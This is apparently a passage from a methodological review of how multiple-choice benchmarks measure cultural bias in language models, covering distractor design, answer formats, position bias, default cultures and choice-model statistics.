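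Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, found that newer models often choose the right answer without seeing the question. All 12 models they tested scored well above chance when given only the options from three well-known benchmarks. GPT-5 reached 56% on ARC, a school science test. They also read the reasoning that three of the models wrote before answering. When a model tried to guess the missing ARC question, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the correct answer, and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one.

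An options-only result is therefore best read together with the model's reasoning. If the model has inferred the question from the options, its choice may already reflect a cultural assumption, and subtracting the options-only result as a baseline would hide part of the bias. If it has used a superficial cue, the test writers need to fix the options. One ARC question asks which of a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine without seeing the question because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. This cue no longer worked after Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove.

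The same trick could distort a cultural test with one foreign option and three local ones. A model could choose or reject the odd one out without knowing either culture. AMAMMERE has two answers from each country, so a model can't find the correct one by counting how many come from each.

Removing the worst answers from the unspecified questions hardly changed the strongest leans. Llama3-70B chose the American answer in 75% of the cases where it picked one of the two best answers, and in 74% when those were the only options. Llama2-7B's share of American answers fell from 55% to 49%, which reversed its slight lean toward America. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) reports the same pattern in a test of what an image model notices in a picture. When the researchers removed every distractor, a strong bias toward one kind of visual cue stayed at 99.9%, but the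 share of choices for the left side fell from 53.3% to 46.7%, turning a weak preference for the left into one for the right. A lean of a few points may therefore reflect the list of options as much as the model.

### Neighbours as wrong answers

Replacing the wrong answers can also change which countries a model seems to know best. In *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models*, Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues (2025) asked six models which country a photograph came from, using 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. In one version, the four wrong options were random countries. In another, they were neighbouring countries, plus some that the researchers judged culturally similar, such as Mexico for Spain.

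Guessing would score 20% in both versions. Average accuracy across countries fell from 75% with random distractors to 62% with similar ones, but the drop varied widely between countries.

| Region of the photographs | Random distractors | Similar distractors |
|---|---|---|
| North America | 80.2% | 73.7% |
| North Africa | 78.9% | 54.3% |
| Western Europe | 77.5% | 57.9% |
| Eastern Europe | 75.9% | 53.4% |
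| Southern Africa | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| South America | 68.7% | 70.9% |

With random distractors, the models did 9 points better on Western Europe than on South America. With similar distractors, they did 13 points worse on Western Europe. Someone who ran only one version might therefore report a Western bias or the reverse, depending on which distractors they used.

Random distractors let a model succeed with very little knowledge. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) gives an example from text, in which a model choosing among random cities can match a person's Persian name to the only Iranian city without knowing anything about the person. Similarly, a model may be able to pick North Korea from a random list just by recognising the general look of East Asia. The models identified North Korean photographs 81% of the time with random distractors and 26%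 of the time with similar ones, barely above chance.

When the wrong options are similar to the right one, the fame of each country also affects the result. Kadiyala and colleagues found that the drops in accuracy came from countries whose photographs the models assigned to a popular neighbour. Accuracy on Eswatini fell from 53% to 29%, while accuracy on South Africa rose from 83% to 94%. A model that answered "South Africa" whenever a picture looked southern African would produce this pattern, scoring high on South Africa even if it could not tell the two countries apart.

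The researchers also asked the models to name the country without giving any options. Accuracy averaged only 25%, and the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often, but they did not consistently favour Western countries. For most North African countries, about 80 to 120 of the 600 answers were "India". Neither multiple-choice version could have revealed this, because India would be among four random distractors in only about 2% of questions about another country, and among similar distractors mainly in questions about its neighbours. Kadiyala and colleagues suspect that the favoured countries are common in the training data or look especially distinctive, but they lacked the data to check.

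### One country at a time

A test can also remove the competition between answer options. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether 21 models can identify which people a norm applies to. It includes 975 universal norms, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 norms tied to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in rice.

In the joint format, the model picked one answer from four countries, "universal" and "none of the above". When the norm belonged to a country, the four countries were the correct one, another from the same region and two from other regions. In the separate format, the model judged the four countries one at a time, answering yes or no to whether the norm was specifically tied to that country's culture.

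Liang and colleagues use "deflation" to mean treating a universal norm as local, and "inflation" to mean treating a local norm as universal. When the models labelled norms as universal or specific without seeing any countries, deflation reached 70% in one model and inflation never passed 8%. When they judged each country separately, inflation was the more common error in all 21 models and reached 33%, while deflation stayed below 2%. Liang and colleagues conclude that changing the format reverses the main type of error.

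Much of the reversal comes from a change in what counts as inflation. In the joint format, inflation means choosing "universal" for a local norm. In the separate format, it means saying yes to at least one wrong country. Choosing one wrong country in the joint format is called displacement instead. The table lines up the most similar behaviours.

| Error | GPT-5.4 | Llama 4 Maverick | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
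|---|---|---|---|
| Universal norm treated as local, joint | 7.7% | 18.4% | 4.2% |
| Universal norm treated as local, separate | 0.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Local norm called universal, joint | 5.1% | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| Local norm given to a wrong country, joint | 22.9% | 30.7% | 16.7% |
| Local norm given to a wrong country, separate | 10.1% | 33.0% | 4.4% |

Llama 4 Maverick's behaviour changed very little, although its inflation rose from 1.8% to 33.0% by the paper's definitions. It had already assigned 30.7% of local norms to a wrong country in the joint format. Saying yes to a wrong country may not be a mistake, either. The chopstick rule also holds in Japan, but a model that said so would count as inflating a Chinese norm.

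The format did affect the answers. All 21 models treated fewer universal norms as local in the separate format, probably because models tend to pick a country when given a list of four. GPT-5.4 gave a wrong country for 23% of local norms when it had to choose, but affirmed one for only 10% when it could say no to each. So more than half of its wrong choices seem to have been best guesses from the list, not answers it would affirm separately. It also gave the right answer less often in the separate format, rejecting the correct country for 55% of local norms. The two tasks are also worded differently, since the joint one asks for the "most likely cultural origin" and the separate one for a specific tie.

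*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found a similar sensitivity when it used cover letters to test models' cultural preferences. Models either compared two letters directly or rated each one separately, and format changes like this often shifted the measured preference by more than one standard deviation of human responses.

ScopeBench's results also need to be corrected for chance. To see whether models confuse neighbours, Liang and colleagues subtract the rate of choosing the two distant countries from the rate of choosing the single nearby one. With two distant countries and only one nearby, choosing among them at random would give a negative difference, so zero isn't neutral here, just as it isn't in TreeProbe's ODLO. The paper nevertheless reads a result near zero as a sign that distance doesn't matter. GPT-5.4 chose the nearby country for 11.2% of local norms and the two distant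 ones for 11.7% together, a difference of −0.5 points, but it chose the nearby country almost twice as often as the average distant one. After the same correction, all 21 models choose the nearby country more often than the average distant one, including the eight for which the paper reports a negative difference.

Separate judgements would also be useful in AMAMMERE. One could ask a model whether a Ghanaian family would keep its coins in a susu box, and ask about a piggy bank in a fresh conversation. A model that said yes to both might have chosen the piggy bank by a narrow margin, while one that said no to the susu box would be missing the Ghanaian answer altogether.

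## Preference when every option is right somewhere

In AMAMMERE's unspecified questions, the piggy bank and the susu box are both right. Some newer tests contain only questions of this kind. *DiSCo*, released in September 2026, includes a question about what people usually have for breakfast. The options are eggs (United States), porridge (West Java), soy milk (China) and toast (United Kingdom). None of them is factually wrong, so a factual mistake about another country can't be the reason a model keeps choosing the American and British options.

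Ignorance can still affect the choice, since a model that hasn't learned that soy milk can be a breakfast is less likely to choose it. Forced choice also rules out the most sensible answer, that breakfast depends on the place. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o which of two cities a user probably lived in. Without any cultural context, it declined to answer 64% of the time.

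The bigger problem is that there is no longer a clear standard to compare the model's answers against. TreeProbe's test with three valid answers still had an expected answer because its questions contained Tibetan cues. Without a cue, people can reasonably disagree about how often each culture's answer should come up.

### What counts as a fair share

The simplest standard is equal shares. With 12 cultures, as in *DiSCo*, each should receive 8.3% of the choices. But that share depends on how the test writers divide up the world. *DiSCo* counts West Java separately from Indonesia, so West Javanese customs can appear under both, while Assam is the only part of India included.

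Using population shares would avoid that problem, but a fair model would then give the Chinese answer most of the time and the British one less than 3% of the time, because China has more than half the people in the 12 places.

Models fall between these two standards. *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 models open questions in 12 languages, such as "What is the emergency phone number?", without naming a place. Among countries that share a language, more populous ones came up more often, but far less than in proportion to their population. A country with ten times the population scored only about 0.19 higher on a scale where 1 is its expected share. Mexico therefore comes up too often relative to Honduras if the standard is equal treatment of countries, and not often enough if it is equal treatment of people.

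A third standard is the user's likely location. Someone who asks for their international phone code in Korean probably wants +82. This is the most useful standard for a chatbot, but language is a rough guide to location, especially for English or Spanish. Mor-Lan and colleagues also had to allow for answers that are right in both places. In the 11 languages other than English, American answers appeared in 50% of replies on average, although 26% would have matched by coincidence. The most common problem was a mild one, in which the model gave the correct local answer and added the American one. This happened in 17.5% of replies. The model replaced the local answer with the American one in 6.5%.

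### DiSCo's default choices

*DiSCo* has 304 questions about food, family and leisure. Its creators took them from BLEND, used a language model to remove the country names, and gave each question four options from different cultures. Some cultures appear more often than others, from 65 to 136 times, so the selection score for culture $c$ starts from choices divided by times offered, like the rate for BLEND's wrong options:

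$$\text{CSD}(c) = \frac{s_c / a_c}{\sum_k s_k / a_k}$$

Here $s_c$ is the number of times the model chose culture $c$'s option, and $a_c$ is the number of times that option was available. Dividing by the sum over all cultures makes the scores add up to 1. In this invented example, a model answers 100 questions, each with options from four of five cultures.

| Culture | Available | Chosen | Rate | Score |
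|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 60 | 24 | 40% | 0.31 |
| US | 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.27 |
| China | 80 | 16 | 20% | 0.15 |
| Greece | 100 | 20 | 20% | 0.15 |
| Ethiopia | 80 | 12 | 15% | 0.12 |

Greece's 20 of the 100 choices look like a fair share only because its option was available every time. Its score is 0.15. The formula doesn't correct for how popular the other options are, so a culture that often appears beside a very popular option will still score lower.

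Six models answered every question with the options in four different orders. On average, the UK scored 0.182 and the US 0.170, together about 35% of the total and twice their equal share. China followed with 0.098, while Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria had 0.030 each. These scores understate the preference on a single question. With four options per question, models choose an average culture's option a quarter of the time when it is available, which is three times its one-twelfth share of the total. Multiplying the scores by three therefore gives a rough estimate of how often the models chose each culture's option when it was available, about 55% for the UK and 9% for Ethiopia.

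The questions are in English, so the likely-location standard would allow some preference for English-speaking countries. That standard wouldn't explain why Britain did as well as the United States, which has about five times as many people. A more likely reason is that some of the British answers are also common elsewhere. People eat toast and eggs for breakfast in many countries, and a model guessing the most common breakfast might well choose them. *DiSCo* credits toast to the UK alone, the same problem as with "go to the park" in BLEND. Mor-Lan and colleagues credit an answer to every country where it is valid, and doing the same here would show how much of the British lead is real.

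### Adding a location

*DiSCo* repeats each question with increasing amounts of context.

| Level | What the prompt adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Nothing | UK and US receive 35% of the total score |
| C1 | The user's location, such as West Java | Models choose the local option 43–57% of the time |
| C2 | The location and a request for a locally appropriate choice | Models choose the local option 50–66% of the time |
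| C3 | One fact about each option, but no location | Scores hardly change from C0 |

The C2 results provide a measure of how far the default persists against instructions, the Prior Stickiness Index:

$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \text{share of local choices at C2}$$

The index, which counts every choice that isn't local, ranged from 0.34 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B to 0.50 for GPT-5.4 Nano. A model choosing at random would score 0.75 and appear more attached to its default than any of the six, although it has no default. The index also counts it as attachment when a model chooses eggs without context and soy milk when the user is in West Java. That model has changed its answer but missed the local one, porridge, perhaps because it lacks information about what people eat there. A better measure would take the questions on which the model's choice without context was not the local one, and count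 how often it repeated that choice when given the location.

*DiSCo* reports that this context makes inequality worse, but the two figures behind that claim seem to be on different scales. They measure the gap between four well-represented cultures (the UK, the US, South Korea and China) and three poorly represented ones (Ethiopia, Northern Nigeria and Assam). The reported gap grew in all six models, from an average of 0.11 at C0 to 0.17 at C2. The C0 figure compares scores that add up to 1 across 12 cultures. The C2 figure fits the other published results only if it compares rates of local choice, each of which could reach 100%. If both gaps are calculated from these rates, using the published averages, the gap shrinks between C0 and C2.

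| How often models chose the culture's option | No context | User located there, local choice requested |
|---|---|---|
| Four well-represented cultures | about 41% | about 65% |
| Three poorly represented cultures | about 11% | about 48% |
| Gap | about 30 points | about 17 points |

The context helped the poorly represented cultures more, though users there would still get the local answer less than half the time.

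The facts at C3 were statements such as "Porridge is a common breakfast in West Java." *DiSCo* treats their small effect as a sign that the preference is deeply entrenched. But a model that already knew the facts would have no reason to change its answer, since the prompt still didn't say where the user was. The small effect is better evidence that ignorance explains little of the preference, unless the models ignored the facts. If the models had avoided Ethiopian options because they didn't recognise them as real answers, the facts should have helped a great deal, but Ethiopia's score rose only from 0.030 to 0.045, and Northern Nigeria's from 0.030 to 0.033.

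### Advice from ten cultures

*CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2026) tests language models on advice, where cultures may disagree about what someone ought to do. Its 2,182 dilemmas cover seven areas of life, including family, work and education. Each dilemma has ten possible answers, one for each cultural cluster in GLOBE, a study of values and leadership in 62 societies. OpenAI's o3 model wrote the answers from descriptions of the clusters, and five reviewers checked that each answer was reasonable for its cluster and didn't name the cluster.

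With ten options, a bias toward the first could easily distort the results. Rahman and Salam arranged the options in a Latin square, which puts each cluster in each position equally often. The models chose the first position a little too often, but this affected the clusters almost equally.

| Cluster | Average share of choices, 17 models |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2% |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4% |
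| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5% |
| Anglo (English-speaking countries) | 11.3% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8% |
| Eastern Europe | 5.6% |

All 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4, where an equal share would be 10%. It also came first in all seven areas of life. Rahman and Salam's label for this worldview, "Western-centric", fits only partly, because the African answers were chosen slightly more often than the Anglo ones, which were barely above an equal share. The strong British and American lean in *DiSCo* evidently doesn't carry over from habits to advice.

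It is also unclear how Nordic this preference is. No Nordic people wrote these answers, and o3 may have made the advice for that cluster more tactful or better balanced than the rest. When explaining their choices, the models mentioned gender equality only about 6% of the time, which doesn't suggest a particular attachment to Nordic values. Giving the same unlabelled answers to people from all ten clusters could settle much of this. If Egyptians and Poles also chose the "Nordic" advice most often, the models would be leaning toward popular advice.

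### Knowing an answer and giving it by default

In English-speaking countries pumpkins are usually orange, but in Japan they are mostly green. When Veselovsky and colleagues asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, it answered "orange". When they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", so its first answer wasn't due to missing information about Japanese pumpkins.

To measure this gap, they wrote or adapted questions with two options, one American and one from another country. Some asked which of two names or cities was more likely to be the user's, and others covered food, customs and laws. They tested seven models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali, with and without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The table gives the share of local answers in their steering experiments, which used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024.

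| Country | Only the language hints at it | The prompt names it |
|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 56% | 91% |
| Russia | 55% | 86% |
| France | 60% | 90% |
| Bangladesh | 62% | 88% |

The first column shows 56% Turkish answers and 44% American ones. This is no American lean if the standard is equal shares, but if the standard is the user's likely location, the model failed on 44% of the questions.

Either way, ignorance is a poor explanation for most of the American answers. Naming Turkey cut them from 44% to 9%, so the model could choose the Turkish answer on at least about four fifths of the questions where it had chosen the American one. Adding a single Turkish word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, also closed much of the gap. Someone who saw only the first column might have concluded that the model needed more Turkish training data.

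A model told that the user lives in Turkey can reject "Chicago" or "whiskey" as American without knowing anything about Turkey, which weakens the estimate. Three or four plausible non-American options would make the comparison much stronger. The main published gap also compares English prompts that name the country with local-language prompts that don't, so difficulty with the language inflates it. That gap was 20 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for the 8B version. For Aya 8B in Bengali it was 68 points, which is too large for poor reading alone to explain. Even with a perfect score when the prompt named Bangladesh, the model would have given the local answer only 32% of the time when the prompt didn't, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

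In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) tested separately what models know about the regions of India and which regions they favour by default. They collected answers from five regions and wrote 79 multiple-choice questions in which every option was right in at least one region. Eight models favoured answers from Central India, with 25–29% of choices, and North India, with 22–26%, when an equal share was about 20%. In a second test, which named the region and asked for a free answer, accuracy differed little between regions. The models therefore favoured Central and North India without knowing them much better than the other regions.

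This is the right pair of tests, but the lean is less certain than its reported significance (p < 0.001) suggests. The models answered each question 30 times, but repeating a question doesn't provide a new sample of Indian customs. With 79 questions, the margin of error on a 20% share is close to nine points if a model usually repeats its answer, so even the highest figure, 28.8%, is only at the edge of that margin. All eight models leaned the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they all answered the same questions.

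Naming the country in a prompt doesn't guarantee that a model's reply will fit it, even when the model picks the right answer in multiple choice. *The Culture Within*, published in October 2026, compared multiple-choice answers with free replies to prompts that gave only the country. When a model answered correctly in multiple choice, its free reply also fitted the country in 65% of cases for Llama, 69% for Gemma and 81% for Qwen.

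A model may also give a Western answer to a question that names another country even when it knows the local answer. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country, American answers made up a larger share of the errors in more accurate models (a correlation of 0.64 among those above 70% accuracy). They conclude that missing knowledge does not fully explain the American default. That is possible, but the questions a strong model still gets wrong are probably about obscure local facts, where one would expect it to fall back on American answers because it lacks the knowledge. Asking those questions several times, as with the Tibetan ones, would help to show whether the model ever gives the local answer.

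### Different models, different defaults

A model's default culture isn't always American. In *CulTrace*, Yu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for defaults inside three small models as they answered questions that named a culture. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the researchers trained a second model to describe in words what each layer represented. They then recorded which wrong cultures appeared in these descriptions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most frequent was Japan, whichever of ten countries the question was about. For Gemma 3 4B, the usual default was the United States.

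When a model was asked about snacks in South Korean shopping malls, the descriptions of its middle layers mentioned Japanese snacks, and those of later layers mentioned Korea. Its final answer was hotteok, a Korean pancake. A default can therefore appear in the middle layers without affecting the answer, and a test that counts choices would miss it. The method is uncertain, though, because the second model may also output "Japan" when it can't identify which culture a layer represents.

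Tests of finished answers support the finding. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave eight models 1,320 open questions in each of 24 languages and told them to pick a place themselves. The models mostly picked countries where the language of the question is official. Among other countries, five models named Japan most often, two named the United States, and one named both equally often. In English, the models named Japan almost as often as all the countries where English is an official language combined.

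This doesn't contradict the American answers about phone numbers, because picking an interesting place to talk about is different from assuming that the user lives there. But it shows that a fixed list of options can hide a model's strongest preference. *DiSCo* includes no Japanese options, so a model with a strong Japanese default would have to choose something else, and the test would record that choice as its preference.

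## Other reasons a model picks a marked option

A count of choices shows which option a model picked but not why. The American option, a piggy bank, may have come first in the list, its name may be common in the model's training text, or another language model may have written the option in wording that models tend to choose. Any of these could make a model pick the American option more often than chance without a cultural preference, and researchers can test for most of them easily.

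### Position and letters

A model usually answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, and it favors some letters or positions in the list apart from what the options say. This preference makes no difference when the content points clearly to one answer, but it may determine the answer when the model can make little of the content.

The proverb test *ADAGE* shows both cases. The table shows how often two models gave each letter on questions whose correct answers were spread almost evenly across the letters.

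| Model and language | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B, Arabic | 255 | 330 | 330 | 307 |
| Aya Expanse 8B, Amharic | 7 | 480 | 226 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 270M, Arabic | 3 | 89 | 35 | 1,095 |

Aya Expanse 8B answered 53.5% of the Arabic questions correctly but only 25.4% of the Amharic ones, where guessing would give 25%. With so little ability in Amharic, it almost always answered B or C. Letter preference can therefore be strongest in the languages a model handles worst, so a comparison of its errors in English and Yorùbá may partly measure a difference in letter preference.

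A model's preference for an option's position changes with the task, so one can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), models chose between two items, such as baby names or invented cities. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the name listed first 82% of the time. GPT-5 Mini was neutral on names (51%) but chose the city listed first only 39% of the time.

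The usual remedy is option rotation. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, asked each four-option question four times, so that every option appeared once in every position, and averaged the probabilities. Testing all 24 possible orders would take six times as many queries, and they cite earlier work in which rotation did about as well.

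If the options are rotated through all four positions, a model that always answers C picks each option once. One marked distractor out of three then gets a third of the errors, which is its chance share. Random shuffling balances positions only on average, so a short test can still put the marked option in a favoured position too often. Rotation does not fully vary which options appear next to each other, since each option is followed by the same one in three of the four orders.

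Rotation also can't recover the information lost when a model chooses an answer by its letter. Suppose a model does this in half of its errors and chooses the marked option in 60% of the rest. After rotation, its marked share is about 47%, so the test understates the model's preference for marked options.

### Familiar and plausible options

A model may pick an option because it names something that appears often in the model's training data. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* measured how common each option is by searching English Wikipedia. For each question, the researchers retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to all the options together, without the question, and assigned each passage to the option it most resembled. An option's prevalence is the share of the five passages assigned to it.

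Correct answers tended to be more prevalent than distractors. Always choosing the most prevalent option would score 34.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 25% for guessing. On three other sets written by people, it would beat guessing by 0.9 to 5.9 points.

The study didn't test which wrong answers models choose, so it shows only that prevalence is a usable cue. In a cultural test, the cue probably favors a wrong answer, because English text mentions piggy banks far more often than susu boxes. A model could then choose the piggy bank for the same reason it chooses a common word over a rare one.

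Asking people which option is more familiar won't solve the problem. The researchers showed 106 people the options alone and asked which term most of the public would recognise. The answers didn't track prevalence, and on one set people chose the more prevalent terms somewhat less often. This may be because people don't bother to write down what everyone knows. An earlier study that the paper cites found "green banana" in books more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

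Human test results are also a poor guide to which wrong answers a model will pick, since it may pick one that few people choose. Säuberli and colleagues compared 18 models with students on about 1,050 questions. Even after they adjusted the models' confidence to fit the students' answers, only a few very large models, on one set of easy reading questions, did significantly better than a baseline that treated all the distractors in a question as equally attractive.

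A cultural test therefore needs both a plausibility rating from people in the tested culture and a prevalence score from text for each option. The prevalence score is crude for a single question, because five passages allow only steps of 20 points. It also depends on which collection of text is used. Correct answers were more prevalent than wrong ones in Wikipedia and in textbooks, but not consistently in a broader collection that included news and forum posts.

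### Who wrote the options

Models may pick some wrong answers because of who wrote them. The best evidence comes from NEST, which has no cultural distractors and tests models on short silent videos of young children and the people around them. In *Before Words, Beyond Speech*, Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) included questions about how someone responds to an action. Each has one distractor written by a trained annotator and two written by a language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, which was given frames from the video and the correct answer.

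Seventeen models made 7,645 errors on these questions. They chose the human-written distractor in 22.1% of those errors, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, and each machine-written one in about 39%. Models related to the one that wrote the distractors chose the human option in 21.0% of their errors, compared with 22.9% for the other models. So the machine-written options seem to attract models in general, not just models related to the one that wrote them. They may be better distractors, or some may be too close to the truth.

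An effect of this size could be mistaken for cultural bias. Suppose a language model writes the Western distractor and local people write the other two. At NEST's ratio, the Western option would get about 47% of the errors even if the tested model had no cultural bias, since 39/(39 + 22 + 22) ≈ 0.47. The ratio may well differ for questions about customs, but the risk applies to AfriNORM, whose default options came from a chatbot.

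Having one author write every option would avoid this. If that isn't practical, each author can write both marked and unmarked distractors, so that the author no longer varies with the culture.

### Errors that many models share

In tests of people, agreement on a wrong answer often reveals a misconception. Diener and colleagues examined the physics test questions where wrong answers were most concentrated, and found that most of those answers matched misconceptions already documented in interviews. When many language models choose the same Western distractor, they may share a cultural bias, but their agreement alone doesn't establish that.

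*ADAGE* uses a baseline of 0.33 for agreement on the most popular wrong answer, which is too low. A higher baseline can be calculated from the paper's counts of how many of its 14 models answered each question correctly.

| Language | Observed agreement | Expected from random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.65 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Japanese | 0.62 | 0.57–0.68 |
| Amharic | 0.53 | about 0.50 |

The ranges depend on how one counts questions that only one model got wrong. In Arabic, the models agree more often than chance would predict, though by much less than the comparison with 0.33 suggests. The Japanese figure could be due to chance. In Amharic, the small excess may come from a shared tendency to answer C, since Aya 8B chose it on 85% of the questions and Aya 35B on about 60%. Two models that are guessing will often agree if both usually answer C.

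Chance can easily look like a pattern. In one Japanese question, a teacher checks exam papers twice before handing them out, and the correct proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Of the seven models that answered wrongly, four chose a proverb about the value of experience. If seven models choose among three distractors at random, the most popular distractor gets 3.7 choices on average.

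A model's ability also affects which wrong answers it picks. In Arabic, Gemma 3 27B, the best model, chose the proverb closest in meaning to the right one 16.2 points more often than a proverb from an unrelated group, while the tiny Gemma 3 270M spread its errors almost evenly. A distractor's meaning can mislead a model only if the model can interpret it to some extent. A marked share that rises from one generation of models to the next may therefore only mean that newer models are better at identifying the most plausible wrong answer.

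### Answers that change

A model may choose the marked option once and a different wrong answer the next time. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mainly studied Jev, a model built to choose directly from a list of options. They also gave six ordinary language models 1,700 exam questions, each with its options in eight different orders, and then eight times in the original order.

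Each model's accuracy varied by less than three percentage points across the eight option orders, but many individual answers changed. When the researchers reversed the options, GPT-6.1-sol lost 56 correct answers, gained 62 and switched from one wrong answer to another on 52 questions. Each of the six models chose at least two different wrong options on between 117 and 663 questions. Some questions had up to 32 options, so a cultural test with three distractors would probably show fewer such changes.

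A model that is given a question eight times and chooses the American option seven times has a consistent tendency. A model that chooses it three times and splits the other five between two local distractors probably has no clear preference among the wrong answers. A test that presents the question only once could record the same American error for both.

Repeating a question in the same order isn't enough to show that a model firmly knows the answer. Twelve imitations of Jev gave identical answers to all eight fixed-order requests on 92–100% of the questions, but when the order changed, they lost 23–64% of their initially correct answers at least once. Most of the ordinary language models' instability was already present with the order fixed, and reordering added only two to seven percentage points to the share of questions on which their answer changed.

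### Estimating the cultural pull

A choice model puts these influences into one formula. It gives each option $j$ a total score and makes the probability of choosing it proportional to the exponential of that score:

$$P(j) = \frac{\exp(v_j + r_j + b\,m_j)}{\sum_k \exp(v_k + r_k + b\,m_k)}$$

Here $v_j$ is the option's plausibility, $r_j$ is the effect of its position, $m_j$ is 1 if the option carries the cultural mark and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the cultural pull. In this invented example, the piggy bank comes first in the list, so its $r_j$ is 0.4.

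| Option | Plausibility | Position | Mark | Chosen if $b = 0$ | Chosen if $b = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susu box (correct) | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 51% | 40% |
| Piggy bank | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 | 28% | 44% |
| Milk tin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 19% | 15% |
| Asanka | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 2% |

With no cultural pull, the piggy bank gets 57% of the errors because it is plausible and comes first. With a pull of 0.7, it gets 73%. Someone who compared 73% with the chance share of 33% would attribute the whole difference to culture, although more than half of it comes from plausibility and position.

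The mark multiplies the odds of choosing an option over an otherwise equal unmarked one by $e^b$. A pull of 0.7 doubles those odds, 0 leaves them unchanged and −0.7 halves them. In the example, the model chooses the piggy bank three times as often as the equally plausible milk tin. Being listed first accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the mark for a factor of 2.

If all of TreeProbe's distractors were equally plausible and position had no effect, its drift score, ODLO, would be $b + 0.69$ in natural logarithms. Claude's score of 0.91 would then mean a pull, $b$, of about 0.22, which raises the odds by roughly a quarter.

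Estimating $b$ requires many questions and outside measurements of plausibility. If each option's plausibility were a free parameter, high plausibility for every American option would fit the data as well as a high $b$. Having ratings and prevalence scores for every option leaves only three things to estimate: the weight of each measurement, the effect of each answer position, and the remaining pull, $b$.

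Blumer and colleagues fitted a statistical model of this kind to language models' choices. Each feature of an item, such as starting with a vowel or appearing first, multiplies the item's odds of being chosen by its own factor. For each type of item, they drew 200 pairs, showed each pair in both orders and worded the question in 50 ways, which made 20,000 comparisons per language model.

They then checked the fitted factors on new pairs that differed in one feature and matched as closely as possible in the rest. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names. Matching can change the conclusion. In the original comparisons, multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of the time, so the models seemed to avoid them or have no preference. In the matched pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 points. The paper doesn't explain the difference,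 but it may be because numbers ending in zero tend to have low digit sums, and the models generally preferred high sums.

A cultural test could use matched pairs too. "An empty Milo tin" and "an empty Folgers tin" describe nearly the same container, but Milo is a malt drink popular in Ghana and Folgers is an American coffee. If a model often chose the Folgers tin as a place for Ghanaian coins but rarely chose the Milo tin, plausibility would be a poor explanation.

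The formula assumes that removing one option leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. AMAMMERE allows a rough check. From Llama3-70B's choices among four options, the formula predicts that the model would choose the best Ghanaian answer about 65% of the time if the two worst answers were removed. It actually did so 67% of the time. The assumption is more likely to fail when two distractors are close substitutes, like the two Western drugs in the African herbal test, because a model that tends to choose Western drugs will split its choices between them.

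### Comparing test-takers of equal ability

This formula is closely related to the nominal response model, which psychometricians have used since Bock published it in 1972. *A Cumulative Ordered Spike-and-Slab Prior for Adaptive Dimension Selection* (2025) describes the model as suited to answers with no natural order, such as multiple-choice options. *HITSnDIFFs* (2024) points out that it is identical to multinomial logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a choice among several categories.

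The choice model splits Bock's single term for an option's attractiveness into plausibility, position and cultural pull. Fei and colleagues fitted Bock's formula to language models and extended it to include position preference, how sharply a model concentrates its probability on one option, and what the model defaults to when a question is hard. Adding a term for the cultural mark to their version would be a small step.

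*HITSnDIFFs* also describes a version by Samejima with a hidden "don't know" choice, where test-takers who make that choice then guess at random. This version would suit Llama's Yorùbá answers, where some errors may be guesses and others responses to the content.

Bock's model also helps compare groups. A question shows differential item functioning if people from different groups who are equal in the trait being tested have different chances of giving a particular response (*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning*, 2026). It shows differential distractor functioning if test-takers of equal ability from different groups choose different wrong answers, or distractors.

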